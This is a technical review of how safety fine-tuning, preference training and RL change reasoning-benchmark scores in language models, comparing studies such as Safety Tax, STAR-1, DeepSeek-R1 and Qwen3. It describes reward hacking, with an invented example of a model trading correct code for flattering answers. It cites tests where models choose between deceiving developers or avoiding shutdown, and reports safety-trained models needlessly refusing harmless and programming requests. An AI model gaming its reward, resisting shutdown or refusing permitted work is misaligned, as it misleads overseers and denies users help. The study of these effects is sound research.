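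The margin also depends on how the base model's weights are stored, so margins from different set-ups can't safely be compared. For the same trained models, Yuan measured an average margin of 7.12 with the compressed 4-bit weights used in training and 2.95 with 16-bit weights.

### A loss without displacement

Yuan's experiment with company filings shows that keeping the chosen answers likely isn't enough to protect a model's other skills. The training loss included an SFT term on the chosen answers, with a weight of 0.5, and averaged log-probabilities over the length of each answer, as SimPO does. The model, Qwen3.5-4B, still lost 30.16 points on sorting queries, 3.52 on writing search commands and 0.55 on extracting facts.

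The SFT term seems to have worked as intended, since the chosen answers ended about as likely as they had started. At least 96% of the margin came from making the rejected answers less likely. On average, each token in the rejected answers became about a million times less likely. So the 30-point loss occurred without any lasting displacement in the training pairs.

However, the correct answers to the test questions became less likely. On average, each token of a correct answer kept 86% of its starting probability in the extraction task, 35% in search commands and 23% in sorting. Tasks that lost more probability also lost more accuracy, but not in proportion. Search commands lost nearly as much probability as sorting labels but only 3.5 points of accuracy. This is possible because the model always wrote its most likely token in these tests, and a correct token can lose a lot of probability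 and still be the most likely.

In the sorting task, the model had to choose one of five fixed labels, such as FILING_ANALYSIS. The table shows the model's accuracy as the margin grew, averaged over eight runs.

| Margin | Correct | Invalid label | Valid but wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 85.2% | 0.1% | 14.8% |
| 1.09 | 81.6% | 0.7% | 17.7% |
| 3.12 | 58.7% | 19.6% | 21.7% |
| 5.13 | 62.6% | 13.3% | 24.1% |
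| 6.73 (end) | 63.6% | 10.6% | 25.8% |

The SFT model had scored 93.75%, so accuracy had already dropped by more than 8 points at the first of these checks. At a margin of around 3, the model began inventing labels in the right style, such as TOTAL_REVENUES_2023_Q2. Later it invented fewer, and accuracy recovered slightly, but it chose the wrong valid label increasingly often. By the end, most of the errors were valid labels for the wrong category. These would still be wrong under more lenient scoring, whereas an evaluator could treat an invented label as a formatting problem.

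The extraction task showed the opposite pattern. At a margin of about 3, the model reworded an average of 37% of its answers and scored 0.616 under strict matching, against 0.988 under lenient scoring. By the end of training, it reworded 9%. An evaluator using strict matching would have seen scores collapse and then recover, even though the model extracted the right facts throughout.

This is a single-author preprint on one small model, and none of its tasks involves mathematical reasoning. The preference pairs were also unusually easy to tell apart, because most rejected answers were shortened copies of the preferred answer with the numbers, dates and section references removed. Final accuracy on sorting ranged from 48.8% to 76.9% across runs, so the damage could have looked very different if only one run had been done.

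The result also doesn't show which part of the training caused the harm. Suppressing the rejected answers could have disturbed the short labels, but so could the SFT term, which kept training the model to write long analyses. Repeating the training without the SFT term would be the obvious control, but Yuan leaves this to future work.

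## Safety fine-tuning of reasoning models

Developers also fine-tune models to refuse harmful requests, and in 2025 this training produced some of the largest reported losses in reasoning. Reasoning models seem to need it more than ordinary assistants, because learning to reason at length often undoes a model's earlier safety training. Developers usually respond with another round of safety fine-tuning after the model learns to reason. Most experiments on this later round used SFT, so they are poor evidence about preference training.

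### Short refusals and reasoned refusals

*Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measured how much this last round harmed reasoning in three open reasoning models with 32 billion parameters: s1.1-32B, LIMO-32B and a model that DeepSeek trained to imitate the solutions of its large reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1. Huang and colleagues treat all three as descendants of the same ordinary assistant, Qwen-32B-Instruct.

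They trained each model by SFT on 1,000 harmful requests with suitable answers, once with each of two datasets. In DirectRefusal, which they built, the "thinking" is always the sentence "I should not answer this question!", and a refusal follows. In SafeChain, which another team made, the thinking is long and depends on the request. For example, when the request is for classified details of FBI investigations, the thinking covers why a person might want them and the fact that sharing them would be illegal, and then a refusal follows.

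Huang and colleagues updated every parameter in training and made five passes through the data. Training s1.1-32B on eight H200 chips took about 10 minutes with DirectRefusal and 15 with SafeChain. They then asked each model 1,000 new harmful questions and used an automatic judge to count the harmful answers. They tested the reasoning of s1.1-32B on AIME, MATH-500 and GPQA, a set of doctoral-level multiple-choice science questions.

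| Model | Harmful answers | AIME | GPQA | MATH-500 | Average of the three tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-32B-Instruct | 16.7% | 16.7% | 40.4% | 65.2% | 40.8% |
| s1.1-32B | 60.4% | 40.0% | 58.6% | 91.6% | 63.4% |
| s1.1-32B after DirectRefusal | 0.8% | 13.3% | 35.4% | 48.8% | 32.5% |
| s1.1-32B after SafeChain | 30.8% | 30.0% | 51.5% | 87.4% | 56.3% |

DirectRefusal nearly eliminated harmful answers but cost 31 points of reasoning accuracy. SafeChain halved the harmful answers and cost 7 points. On MATH-500, that means 214 fewer correct solutions after DirectRefusal and 21 fewer after SafeChain. (AIME has only 30 problems, so SafeChain's drop from 12 correct answers to 9 could easily be luck.)

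The other two models, which Huang and colleagues tested only on GPQA, showed the same pattern. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

| Model | Harmful answers, DirectRefusal | GPQA, DirectRefusal | Harmful answers, SafeChain | GPQA, SafeChain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | −59.6 | −23.2 | −29.6 | −7.1 |
| DeepSeek's model | −44.4 | −15.2 | −8.6 | −1.0 |
| LIMO-32B | −28.3 | −14.6 | +1.0 | −8.1 |

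Training on short refusals (DirectRefusal) lowered reasoning scores more than training on reasoned ones (SafeChain) in every case, but it also made the models much safer. LIMO-32B lost 8 points after SafeChain training and became no safer. A fairer comparison would stop DirectRefusal training early, once it had reduced harmful answers as much as SafeChain did, and compare the reasoning losses at that point.

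### What the short refusals did to the model

After DirectRefusal training, s1.1-32B scored lower on all three tests than the ordinary assistant it was trained from. If the training had only taught it to skip its long thinking, we would expect it to score about as well as the assistant, which got 65% on MATH-500. It got 49%, so the training probably did other harm too.

Refusal is the most obvious possible explanation for the drop in reasoning scores. The training data contained no harmless questions, so a model could fit it perfectly by refusing everything. Huang and colleagues don't report how often their models refused a maths problem. But Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, trained smaller reasoning models on the same data and mention in an appendix that the fully fine-tuned ones often refused programming tasks.

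Xue and Mirzasoleiman noticed this because of a quirk in the testing software, which was designed for older models and began each answer with a sentence announcing a Python script. This sentence made models that would have refused write the script, and it kept normal reasoning models from reasoning before they answered. The software therefore raised the scores of models that safety training had damaged and lowered those of undamaged ones. Xue and Mirzasoleiman removed the sentence, which they suspect explains some odd coding scores in the original SafeChain paper. That paper had reported that safety training could even improve reasoning on some tests.

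To find out how many of the lost points come from refusals, someone would have to count the refusals in the maths answers and rescore the rest.

Huang and colleagues give an example that they think may show a loss of ability. They asked s1.1-32B for the Spanish equivalent of an English swear word. The model thought for hundreds of words and found one, which the judge marked as harmful. After SafeChain training, it thought for less time and wrongly concluded that Spanish had no direct equivalent starting with the same letter. A single answer can't show that the model's ability declined.

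*Safety Tax* does not test preference training. Huang and colleagues also acknowledge that their findings might not carry over to safety training by reinforcement learning, which DeepSeek used in the last stage of training R1.

### An earlier warning about refusals

In August 2023, Bekbayev, Chun and colleagues (2023), in *The Poison of Alignment*, had reported a similar effect in ordinary assistants. They applied SFT to LLaMA 2, an open base model with 7 billion parameters, using chats from their own app and a public dataset. For a second version, they first deleted what they called "aligned" answers, in which the assistant is reluctant to give what the user asked for. (Many of the requests in question were harmless, they noted.)

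| Test | LLaMA 2 | SFT with refusals | SFT without refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 45.9 | 45.6 | 49.3 |
| BBH (a mixture of hard tasks) | 32.0 | 34.3 | 35.7 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 14.0 | 9.2 | 12.2 |
| DROP (reading with arithmetic) | 31.6 | 22.6 | 28.1 |

The paper reports a harm of 4–33%, but these figures are relative. The 33% is the difference between solving 15 and 20 of HumanEval's 164 problems. On HumanEval and DROP, the model trained without refusals still did worse than LLaMA 2, so refusals can't have caused the whole loss.

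Deleting the refusals also removed about a third of the data. Bekbayev and colleagues had found that training for more than one pass made their models worse, so a shorter run might have helped regardless of which examples they deleted. They did not test this by training a model with a random third of the data removed. This study also used SFT, with no preference training in either version.

### Safety training at a lower cost

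Wang, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *STAR-1*, found a much smaller loss of reasoning ability from full SFT on the same number of examples. They began with about 41,000 harmful requests and wrote a safety policy for each of eight categories, such as privacy or self-harm. They gave DeepSeek-R1 each request with the relevant policy, and it produced its reasoning and an answer. GPT-4o graded the results, and they kept only examples with full marks for safety, relevance to the policy and sound reasoning. That left 2,368, which they cut to 1,000 while keeping a mix of topics.

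The researchers fine-tuned five models that DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1. The safety score is the share of responses that were safe, averaged over four tests, and the reasoning score is the average accuracy on five tests.

| Model size | Safety before | Safety after | Reasoning before | Reasoning after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 35.8% | 90.3% | 44.2% | 43.0% |
| 7 billion | 45.4% | 93.3% | 60.4% | 57.4% |
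| 8 billion | 55.7% | 94.6% | 56.3% | 55.2% |
| 14 billion | 64.5% | 95.6% | 70.2% | 68.8% |
| 32 billion | 68.4% | 96.1% | 74.8% | 76.1% |

The average loss was 1.1 points, and even that is uncertain. AIME counts for a fifth of the reasoning score, so one AIME problem moves the score by two thirds of a point, and each model made only one attempt. MMLU-Pro, the largest of the five tests, is much less noisy because it has about 12,000 questions, and the models gained an average of 0.2 points on it.

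A survey from later that year, *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025), nevertheless says in its definition of the safety tax that safety fine-tuning "will inevitably sacrifice" general performance. The 32-billion-parameter model in the table is a counterexample, at least on these tests.

Safety training did make the models refuse more harmless requests, which a developer who checked only maths and science scores would have missed. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested the 7-billion-parameter model on harmless questions from XSTest, a benchmark for needless refusals. The model refused 1.6% of them before STAR-1 training and 36.4% after. With SafePath, a rival method, it refused 41.2%.

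Wang and colleagues had also noticed the needless refusals, so they added as many as 915 harmless requests to the training data. These resembled the harmful requests but were paired with helpful answers. On average across two models, the share of harmless XSTest questions that the models didn't refuse rose from 68.9% to 78.1%. The safety score fell from 94.0% to 90.3%, and the reasoning score rose from 56.3% to 57.2%.

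STAR-1 is a small public version of deliberative alignment, a method OpenAI published in December 2024 that trains a model to reason through written safety policies before it answers. Wang and colleagues credit this method with balancing safety and general ability better than earlier efforts. But OpenAI's method relies on private data and combines SFT with reinforcement learning, so outsiders cannot easily repeat the work or tell which stage protected the model's abilities.

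### The same refusals with fewer changes to the model

Xue and Mirzasoleiman kept the DirectRefusal data and changed how the model learned from it. They used LoRA, which trains only a small set of added parameters. A language model's parameters are arranged in large tables of numbers, or matrices. LoRA replaces each chosen matrix $W$ with

$$W' = W+\frac{\alpha}{r}\,BA$$

where $B$ has only $r$ columns, $A$ has only $r$ rows, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the change. With $r=1$, a matrix of 5,000 by 5,000 numbers gets 10,000 trainable numbers instead of 25 million, and the change can affect only one direction in the matrix's output.

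They chose this because refusing seems to be a simple behavior inside a model. Earlier research had found that one or a few directions in a model's internal states largely control whether it refuses. But when Xue and Mirzasoleiman fine-tuned a whole model to refuse, the changes in most layers were spread over the equivalent of 40 to 100 directions. Most of these changes were presumably unnecessary, and some may have damaged reasoning.

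With $r=1$, three reasoning models (7B, 8B and 14B parameters) became about as safe as their fully fine-tuned versions and kept most of their accuracy on AIME, GPQA and programming. The 14B model lost a little accuracy on programming and the 8B model lost a little on AIME, while the 7B model improved. Each accuracy figure is an average over eight attempts per question, so it varies less than the result of a single run.

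The paper backs this up with a simplified model in which both skills are linear functions. If $r$ is large enough to learn the new skill, the loss on the old one is at most about

$$C\cdot\frac{\Delta}{d}$$

where $C$ is the loss of a model that has forgotten the old skill and always outputs zero, $\Delta$ is the number of directions beyond those the new skill needs, and $d$ measures how many directions the old skill is spread over. With three directions too many, a skill with $d=118.5$ loses at most 2.5% of $C$, and one with $d=15.5$ up to 19%. Full fine-tuning in this model erases the old skill entirely. That is far harsher than anything in real models, partly because the calculation assumes that the two skills have no useful inputs in common.

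The theory predicts that LoRA should protect complicated skills better than simple ones. Xue and Mirzasoleiman tested this on a 1.5-billion-parameter assistant that doesn't reason at length, and LoRA no longer gave a good trade-off. They suggest this is because following instructions is simpler than reasoning, but the assistant was also much smaller than the other models, which might matter just as much.

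The LoRA study used the same short refusals as Huang and colleagues, for the same purpose, but its training caused hardly any loss of reasoning ability, while theirs caused a great deal. So training a model to refuse harmful requests does not have to cause a large loss, even when the refusals are short.

### Teaching good behavior in pretraining

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, moved part of safety training into pretraining. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on text that included about 1% synthetic documents in which AI systems behave well in high-stakes situations. They then gave each model scenarios with two possible actions, one misaligned, such as deceiving its developers or avoiding being shut down.

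The ordinary model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance, while the model with the added documents chose it 9% of the time. On scenarios for which nobody had written documents, the rates were 40% and 6%. A difference remained after both models went through identical SFT and DPO.

The added documents lowered average performance across seven common benchmarks by at most 4 percentage points. That is small compared with the drop in *Safety Tax*, but not compared with the drop in STAR-1. The comparison is loose because the models tested here weren't reasoning models, and choosing between two actions is a different skill from refusing a harmful request.

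### Removing the harmful part of each update

*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* offers a more targeted remedy, which can be added to either SFT or DPO. It assumes that part of the damage occurs because a step that makes the model safer also happens to move it in a direction that makes it worse at something else. The method removes that part of the step:

1. Take a few hundred examples of abilities worth keeping. In the main experiments, these were 200 general requests and 200 questions that test truthfulness.
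2. For each kind of example, compute the gradient, which is the direction in which the model's loss on those examples rises fastest.
3. Turn these gradients into perpendicular directions of length one, $u_1, u_2,\dots$
4. At each training step, compute the safety gradient $g$ and subtract the part of it that lies along those directions.
5. Repeat the first three steps regularly, because the gradients change as the model does. The paper does this every 30 steps in SFT and every 5 in DPO.

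The fourth step uses the formula

$$\tilde g = g-\sum_j \langle g,u_j\rangle\,u_j$$

and the model then moves by $-\eta\tilde g$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. To see what this does, imagine a model with only two parameters. The loss on general tasks rises along $u=(1,0)$, and the safety gradient is $g=(-3,4)$. An ordinary step with $\eta=0.1$ moves the parameters by $(0.3,-0.4)$, which lowers the safety loss by about 2.5 but raises the general loss by about 0.3. Here $\langle g,u\rangle=-3$, so the projected gradient is $(0,4)$. The step becomes $(0,-0.4)$, which leaves the general loss unchanged and lowers the safety loss by about 1.6.

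The protection therefore reduces safety progress at each step. It also holds only for small steps and only for the abilities in the reference examples. The formula removes the step's entire component along $u$, even when that component would help.

The paper tested this on two ordinary assistants, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In the table, the safety score measures how well a model resists harmful requests disguised by two jailbreak methods, and IFEval again measures how well it follows instructions.

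| Safety training | Qwen safety | Qwen IFEval | Qwen MMLU | Llama safety | Llama IFEval | Llama MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.8 | 64.3 | 73.5 | 56.6 | 67.3 | 71.1 |
| SFT | 90.5 | 57.3 | 72.0 | 97.3 | 57.1 | 70.0 |
| SFT with projection | 87.4 | 63.0 | 73.2 | 94.8 | 60.3 | 70.9 |
| DPO | 63.6 | 63.2 | 73.4 | 97.7 | 41.2 | 66.2 |
| DPO with projection | 72.6 | 63.4 | 72.8 | 85.9 | 63.8 | 71.6 |

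Projection recovered most of what Qwen lost on IFEval after SFT but lowered its safety score by 3 points. Lin and colleagues' preferred remedy, averaging the weights with the starting model's, recovered almost as much but cut the safety score to 66.7. When the reference directions were never refreshed, IFEval stayed at 58.0, barely better than with plain SFT.

The paper's headline figure is harder to interpret. For Qwen after SFT followed by DPO, projection raised the "average gain" over the starting model from 33.98% to 42.74%. We can reproduce these numbers from the published scores by averaging the relative changes on ten tests. Calculated that way, about 7.5 of the 8.8 points come from a single test of obscure facts. The starting model scored 3.3% on that test, and projection raised accuracy from 0.5% to 3.0%, a small recovery in absolute terms.

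The evidence on reasoning is limited, and neither assistant is a reasoning model. On GSM8K, projection raised Qwen's score from 89.6% to 90.8% after SFT and from 90.7% to 91.2% after DPO. But the paper reports no GSM8K score from before the safety training, so we can't tell whether that training had lowered the score.

After safety training with DPO, Qwen lost almost nothing on these two ability tests, though it also became only moderately safer. Llama lost 26 points on IFEval and 5 on MMLU, more than it lost after SFT. IFEval doesn't test reasoning, but a drop of 26 points would still alarm a developer.

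### Is it the refusing or the imitation?

SFT trains a model to imitate text that may be very unlike its own, while reinforcement learning trains it on answers it wrote itself. If the harm to reasoning comes from imitating unfamiliar text, the safety tax is largely a result of the training method.

Two studies from 2025 outside safety training support this. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan and colleagues trained versions of one model on maths alone. SFT often made the model worse at other tasks, while reinforcement learning mostly preserved its performance on them. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld and colleagues compared the two methods at equal success on a new task and again found that reinforcement learning caused less forgetting. The amount of forgetting closely followed the KL divergence from the starting model, measured on the new task.

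A short calculation shows how this could apply to refusals. Suppose a model already responds safely to some request with probability $p$. Of all the models that always respond safely, the closest to it keeps the safe answers in their original proportions and drops the others. Each safe answer becomes $1/p$ times as likely, so the divergence is

$$\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}=\ln\frac{1}{p}$$

s1.1-32B gave harmless answers to about 40% of the test questions, and with $p=0.4$ the divergence is only 0.92. Now suppose that training forces the model to write one particular refusal of 50 tokens, each of which it would have chosen half the time. The divergence is then $50\ln 2$, or about 35. Nearly all of that comes from the wording and very little from the decision to refuse.

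Reinforcement learning tends to keep a model close to where it started, because it can reward only answers that the model writes. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) moves the model toward its training examples, however far they are from what the model would write. A fixed thought like "I should not answer this question!" is probably very different from how a reasoning model usually starts its reasoning.

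SFT could avoid the problem by using examples close to the model's own writing. Shenfeld and colleagues tested this in a toy task, using training data designed to stay as close to the starting model as possible, and SFT caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Huang and colleagues suggested a similar explanation for why DeepSeek's model lost only one point on GPQA after SafeChain training. A relative of DeepSeek-R1 wrote the SafeChain data, so the text may have been familiar to the model. But the training reduced that model's harmful answers by only 8.6 points, so its GPQA score may have barely dropped because it learned little from the training.

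Wang and colleagues' results fit the same explanation, since R1 wrote their examples and their models had learned to imitate R1. Their learning rate was also only a fifth of Huang and colleagues', which alone could have made the loss of reasoning ability smaller. They also trained versions on STAR-1 with the reasoning removed. Measuring how well those versions reasoned would have been an excellent test of whether short answers cause the damage, but they reported only how safe the versions were. Longer reasoning isn't always better. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites research in which safety examples with shorter reasoning gave a better balance between safety and ability.

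*Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) gives some further support from the opposite kind of training. It examined whether models stay trustworthy when they are trained to reason, and compared SFT, reinforcement learning and distillation from a stronger model. SFT changed the models' existing behavior most, including when they refused and how often they wrote toxic text.

DPO caused a large loss in Llama and did more damage than SFT, even though DPO is a form of preference training. But GPT-4o-mini had written the preferred refusals, so DPO was also pushing Llama toward another model's text. If that is the reason for the loss, whose answers a model learns from matters more than the choice between SFT and preference training. Preference training on a model's own answers, as in RLHF, might then do fairly little damage.

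Testing this properly would require training copies of one reasoning model to the same level of safety in several ways: SFT on another model's refusals, SFT on its own refusals, DPO on each, and reinforcement learning. The copies' maths scores could then be compared, with refusals counted separately. *SAVeR²* (2026) is a step towards such a test because it uses RLVR to make reasoning models safer. But it begins with SFT on safety reasoning, so comparing the model before and after the whole process would not separate the effects of SFT and RLVR.

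## Preference rewards in the training of reasoning models

When OpenAI made InstructGPT, neither SFT nor RLHF was aimed at mathematics, so people worried about how much of the base model's reasoning would survive. Developers now train reasoning directly with RLVR, which rewards correct answers, and preference training is one stage alongside RLVR.

Applying RLVR directly to a base model can greatly improve its accuracy. In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters, with RLVR and no prior SFT. Over 10,400 training steps, the model, which they called R1-Zero, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% in average single-attempt accuracy on AIME 2024. The paper came out in January 2025, and Nature published it that September.

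A model that gains 62 points in maths and then loses two or three in a later stage is still far better at maths than its base model. Comparing the finished assistant with the base model could therefore completely hide a loss from preference training.

*Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models*, a survey by Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), treats alignment and RLVR as separate stages. But its comparison of models before and after reinforcement learning includes GPT-4o (9.3% on AIME) and OpenAI's o1 (79.2%). Both are finished products, so the gap between their scores can't show what any one stage did. Better evidence comes from developers of open models who published scores after each stage.

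### DeepSeek-R1 stage by stage

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. To make a model that people would want to use, Guo and colleagues went back to the base model and trained it in four stages:

1. SFT on a few thousand long solutions, rewritten in a conversational style.
2. RLVR on maths, code, science and logic, with an extra reward for reasoning in one language.
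3. SFT on about 800,000 examples. Roughly 600,000 were reasoning problems with solutions sampled from the stage 2 model, and the rest covered writing, factual questions and other general tasks.
4. More RLVR, joined near the end by reward models for helpfulness and safety.

The table shows some of the scores. LiveCodeBench consists of recent programming problems, and Codeforces is a programming contest site with a chess-style rating system. The last two rows are chat benchmarks in which a language model judges the replies.

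| Test | R1-Zero | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 (R1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| Chinese maths olympiad | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 77.3 | 78.8 |
| MATH-500 | 95.9 | 94.2 | 95.9 | 95.4 | 97.3 |
| GPQA | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench | 50.0 | 57.5 | 63.5 | 64.6 | 65.9 |
| Codeforces rating | 1444 | 1534 | 1687 | 1746 | 2029 |
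| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| Arena-Hard | 53.6 | 77.0 | 73.2 | 75.6 | 92.3 |

Only stage 4 used preference rewards, and every score in the table rose in that stage. The chat scores rose most, but the Codeforces rating also rose, by 283 points.

The finished R1 still scores 9 points below R1-Zero on the Chinese olympiad and 4 points below it on GPQA. Preference rewards can't be the reason, because the gaps were slightly larger after stage 3, before the model had received any. Other efforts to make the model pleasant to use may still have weakened its reasoning.

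Stage 4 doesn't isolate the effect of preference rewards either. It lasted 1,700 steps, and Guo and colleagues used preference rewards only in the last 400, while the rewards for correct maths and code continued throughout. They give no scores from step 1,300, so the model's maths and coding could have improved until then and slipped a little afterwards without the table showing it.

The helpfulness reward came from a reward model trained on comparisons made by DeepSeek-V3, the company's ordinary assistant. DeepSeek-V3 compared each pair of answers four times, with the order shuffled, and the researchers averaged the results. They kept 66,000 pairs with a clear winner, all on questions that didn't call for reasoning. They also kept the chosen and rejected answers similar in length overall, so that the reward model wouldn't score answers higher just for being long.

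DeepSeek-V3 judged responses using the prompt format of Arena-Hard, one of the two chat benchmarks in the table. Some of R1's 17-point gain on Arena-Hard may therefore reflect training to score well with that kind of judge.

In stage 2, the researchers made the reasoning easier to read by adding a reward for keeping the chain of thought in the intended language. The reward was the share of words in that language, so if English was intended and 900 words out of 1,000 were in English, the model got 0.9. In a separate experiment this reward slightly lowered performance, but the researchers kept it because people prefer reasoning they can read. No reward model was involved, so even a simple rule can slightly lower performance if it rewards something other than correctness.

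### Reward hacking

Guo and colleagues limited the preference rewards to 400 steps because they found that longer training on them could lead to reward hacking, in which a model learns to score higher without getting better at what its developers wanted. A plot in a supplement to *DeepSeek-R1* shows the reward rising while coding performance falls.

In an invented example, a model can answer programming requests in two styles. Its plain answers pass the tests 70% of the time and get an average score of 2.0 from the reward model. Its friendly answers, with tidy headings and a confident explanation, pass 50% of the time and score 2.5. The reward model scores the code without running it, so it can't detect the difference in quality. If training moves the model entirely from plain answers to friendly ones, the average reward rises by 0.5 and the pass rate falls by 20 percentage points.

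A program that runs the tests would catch this at once. The researchers had seen learned reward models fail on reasoning problems in large-scale training, so they did not use them for those problems.

Their training algorithm, called GRPO, may add to the danger. For each question, the model writes a group of answers (16 in R1's training), and the algorithm compares each answer's reward $r_i$ with the rest of the group:

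$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

Training makes answers with a positive $A_i$ more likely and those with a negative $A_i$ less likely. Suppose the model solves a maths problem in 4 of 16 attempts, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Each correct answer then has an $A_i$ of about +1.73, and each wrong one about −0.58. Once the model solves the problem every time, all 16 rewards are equal, so every $A_i$ is 0 and the model learns nothing more from the problem.

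A preference reward model rarely gives 16 different answers the same score. Even if they all score between 2.00 and 2.02, dividing by the standard deviation makes those differences as large as the ones between right and wrong answers. The model being trained therefore still gets full-sized updates when its answers are equally good and their scores differ mostly because of the reward model's errors. This follows from the formula, but Guo and colleagues don't say how much it contributed to the reward hacking they saw.

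The KL penalty offers little protection here. Its weight in the first stage of reinforcement learning was 0.001, and the researchers replaced the reference model with the current one every 400 steps, so the penalty applied only to drift since the last replacement. They did this because learning to write long chains of thought moves a model far from its starting point.

They took one more precaution. The helpfulness reward model saw only the final summary that R1 gives the user, so it couldn't favor reasoning that merely looked impressive. (The safety reward model read everything.) This doesn't keep the preference reward from affecting the reasoning, however. In the basic form of this kind of training, which Liu and colleagues set out in their survey, the update for one answer is proportional to

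$$A\sum_{t}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})$$

where the sum runs over every token $y_t$ that the model wrote, and $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before it. The same $A$ multiplies all of them. If the model thinks for 5,000 tokens and then writes a summary of 300, about 94% of the tokens that a well-liked summary makes more likely belong to the thinking. A habit of thought that tends to precede charming summaries will spread, whether or not it helps with anything else.

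Forgetting could also explain the fall in coding performance. The reward model learned from questions that didn't involve reasoning, so a long run on general requests could have made the model lose some of its programming skill. Human ratings of the later answers to those requests could distinguish forgetting from reward hacking. If people still preferred the later answers, the reward was still working as intended and the lost coding skill was a side effect. Otherwise, the model had learned to exploit flaws in the reward model.

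### Qwen3 and the cost of a general-purpose model

The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (Yang, Li and colleagues, May 2025) describes a small loss in reasoning that the developers said they had chosen to accept. Their training sequence was much like DeepSeek's. It began with SFT on long solutions, followed by reinforcement learning on 3,995 problems with checkable answers. The third stage, "thinking mode fusion", taught the model to answer either after a long chain of thought or immediately, depending on a flag that the user sets. The fourth was reinforcement learning on more than 20 kinds of general task.

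The table shows the scores of Qwen3-32B after each of the last three stages, in thinking mode.

| Test | After reasoning RL | After fusion | After general RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 83.8 | 81.9 | 81.4 |
| LiveCodeBench | 68.4 | 67.2 | 65.7 |
| GPQA | 68.8 | 69.0 | 68.4 |
| Arena-Hard | 86.8 | 89.4 | 93.8 |
| IFEval | 73.0 | 78.4 | 85.0 |

The model lost 2.4 points on AIME and 2.7 on LiveCodeBench. About four fifths of the AIME loss, 1.9 points, came from fusion, which was supervised fine-tuning and used no preference rewards. To protect the model's reasoning, the team used its own correct solutions as the thinking examples, so the loss from fusion probably came from the other half of the data, in which the model answers without thinking.

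General RL lowered the AIME score by another 0.5 points and the LiveCodeBench score by 1.5. The AIME change is too small to mean much. Yang and colleagues ran each of the 30 problems 64 times, and even with that many attempts, chance alone can move the difference between two scores by as much as 1.2 points. The 1.9-point drop during fusion is a little more convincing.

Preference rewards may not have caused even the losses in general RL, because that stage combined three kinds of reward. Rules checked things like format, another language model compared some answers with a reference answer, and a reward model trained on human preferences scored responses to open-ended requests. The stage also trained the model to use software tools and follow detailed instructions. Repeating the stage without the preference reward would isolate its effect, but the report doesn't include such a run.

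When the model answered without thinking, general RL raised its AIME score from 28.5 to 31.0 and its GPQA score from 50.4 to 54.6. The same training slightly hurt its performance when it did think, but given these gains, that drop doesn't look like a general loss of mathematical ability.

Yang and colleagues suspect that training on a broader range of tasks weakened the model's specialized skill on hard problems. They decided that the added versatility was worth the loss. The model gained 7 points on Arena-Hard and 12 on IFEval, while its scores fell in relative terms by about 3% on AIME and 4% on LiveCodeBench. Both losses are well below the 10% that Leike thought might be prohibitive.

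R1's maths and coding scores rose in its last stage of training, while Qwen3's fell slightly. This may be because DeepSeek kept training on maths and code while it added the preference rewards, whereas the Qwen team doesn't list mathematics among its target skills for general RL. OpenAI had mixed pretraining text into InstructGPT's RLHF to limit similar losses. But DeepSeek's and Qwen's data and models differed in so many other ways that this explanation is only a guess.

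### Maths scores before and after DPO

Two reports from Ai2 separate preference training more cleanly from the stages around it. In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) introduced the name RLVR and used the method as the last of three stages, after SFT and DPO. They built the preference pairs for DPO by comparing answers from their own SFT model with answers from other language models. The table gives the results for their largest model, trained from the 405-billion-parameter base version of Llama 3.1.

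| Test | SFT | After DPO | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 63.4 | 59.9 | 67.3 |
| GSM8K | 93.6 | 94.2 | 95.5 |
| BBH (a mixture of hard tasks) | 88.0 | 88.8 | 88.6 |
| HumanEval, ten attempts | 95.7 | 97.2 | 95.9 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 30.4 | 49.8 | 51.4 |

DPO lowered this model's MATH score by 3.5 points, so preference training can reduce a maths score even in a model large enough that many people would expect no loss. A change of answer format is a less likely explanation than it was for InstructGPT, because Lambert and colleagues used a scorer that accepts different layouts. But DPO also raised the scores on three other tests that involve reasoning. The gain on GSM8K was about eight problems out of 1,319, and the gain on HumanEval was two or three out of 164.

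RLVR, which in this recipe targets mathematics and precise instructions, then added 7.4 points on MATH. The finished model scored 3.9 points above the SFT model. These figures don't show whether preference training did any lasting harm, because they don't include a model trained with RLVR directly after SFT, without DPO.

Ai2 made that comparison for its next family of models. The team behind *Olmo 3* (2025) ran 1,000 steps of RLVR on a model with 7 billion parameters, once starting from the SFT version and once from the version after DPO. Both improved, but the one that had been through DPO consistently did better across a selection of the benchmarks for its reasoning models. So in this case preference training was a good preparation for RLVR. (Each run used problems that suited its own starting point, so the training data weren't identical.)

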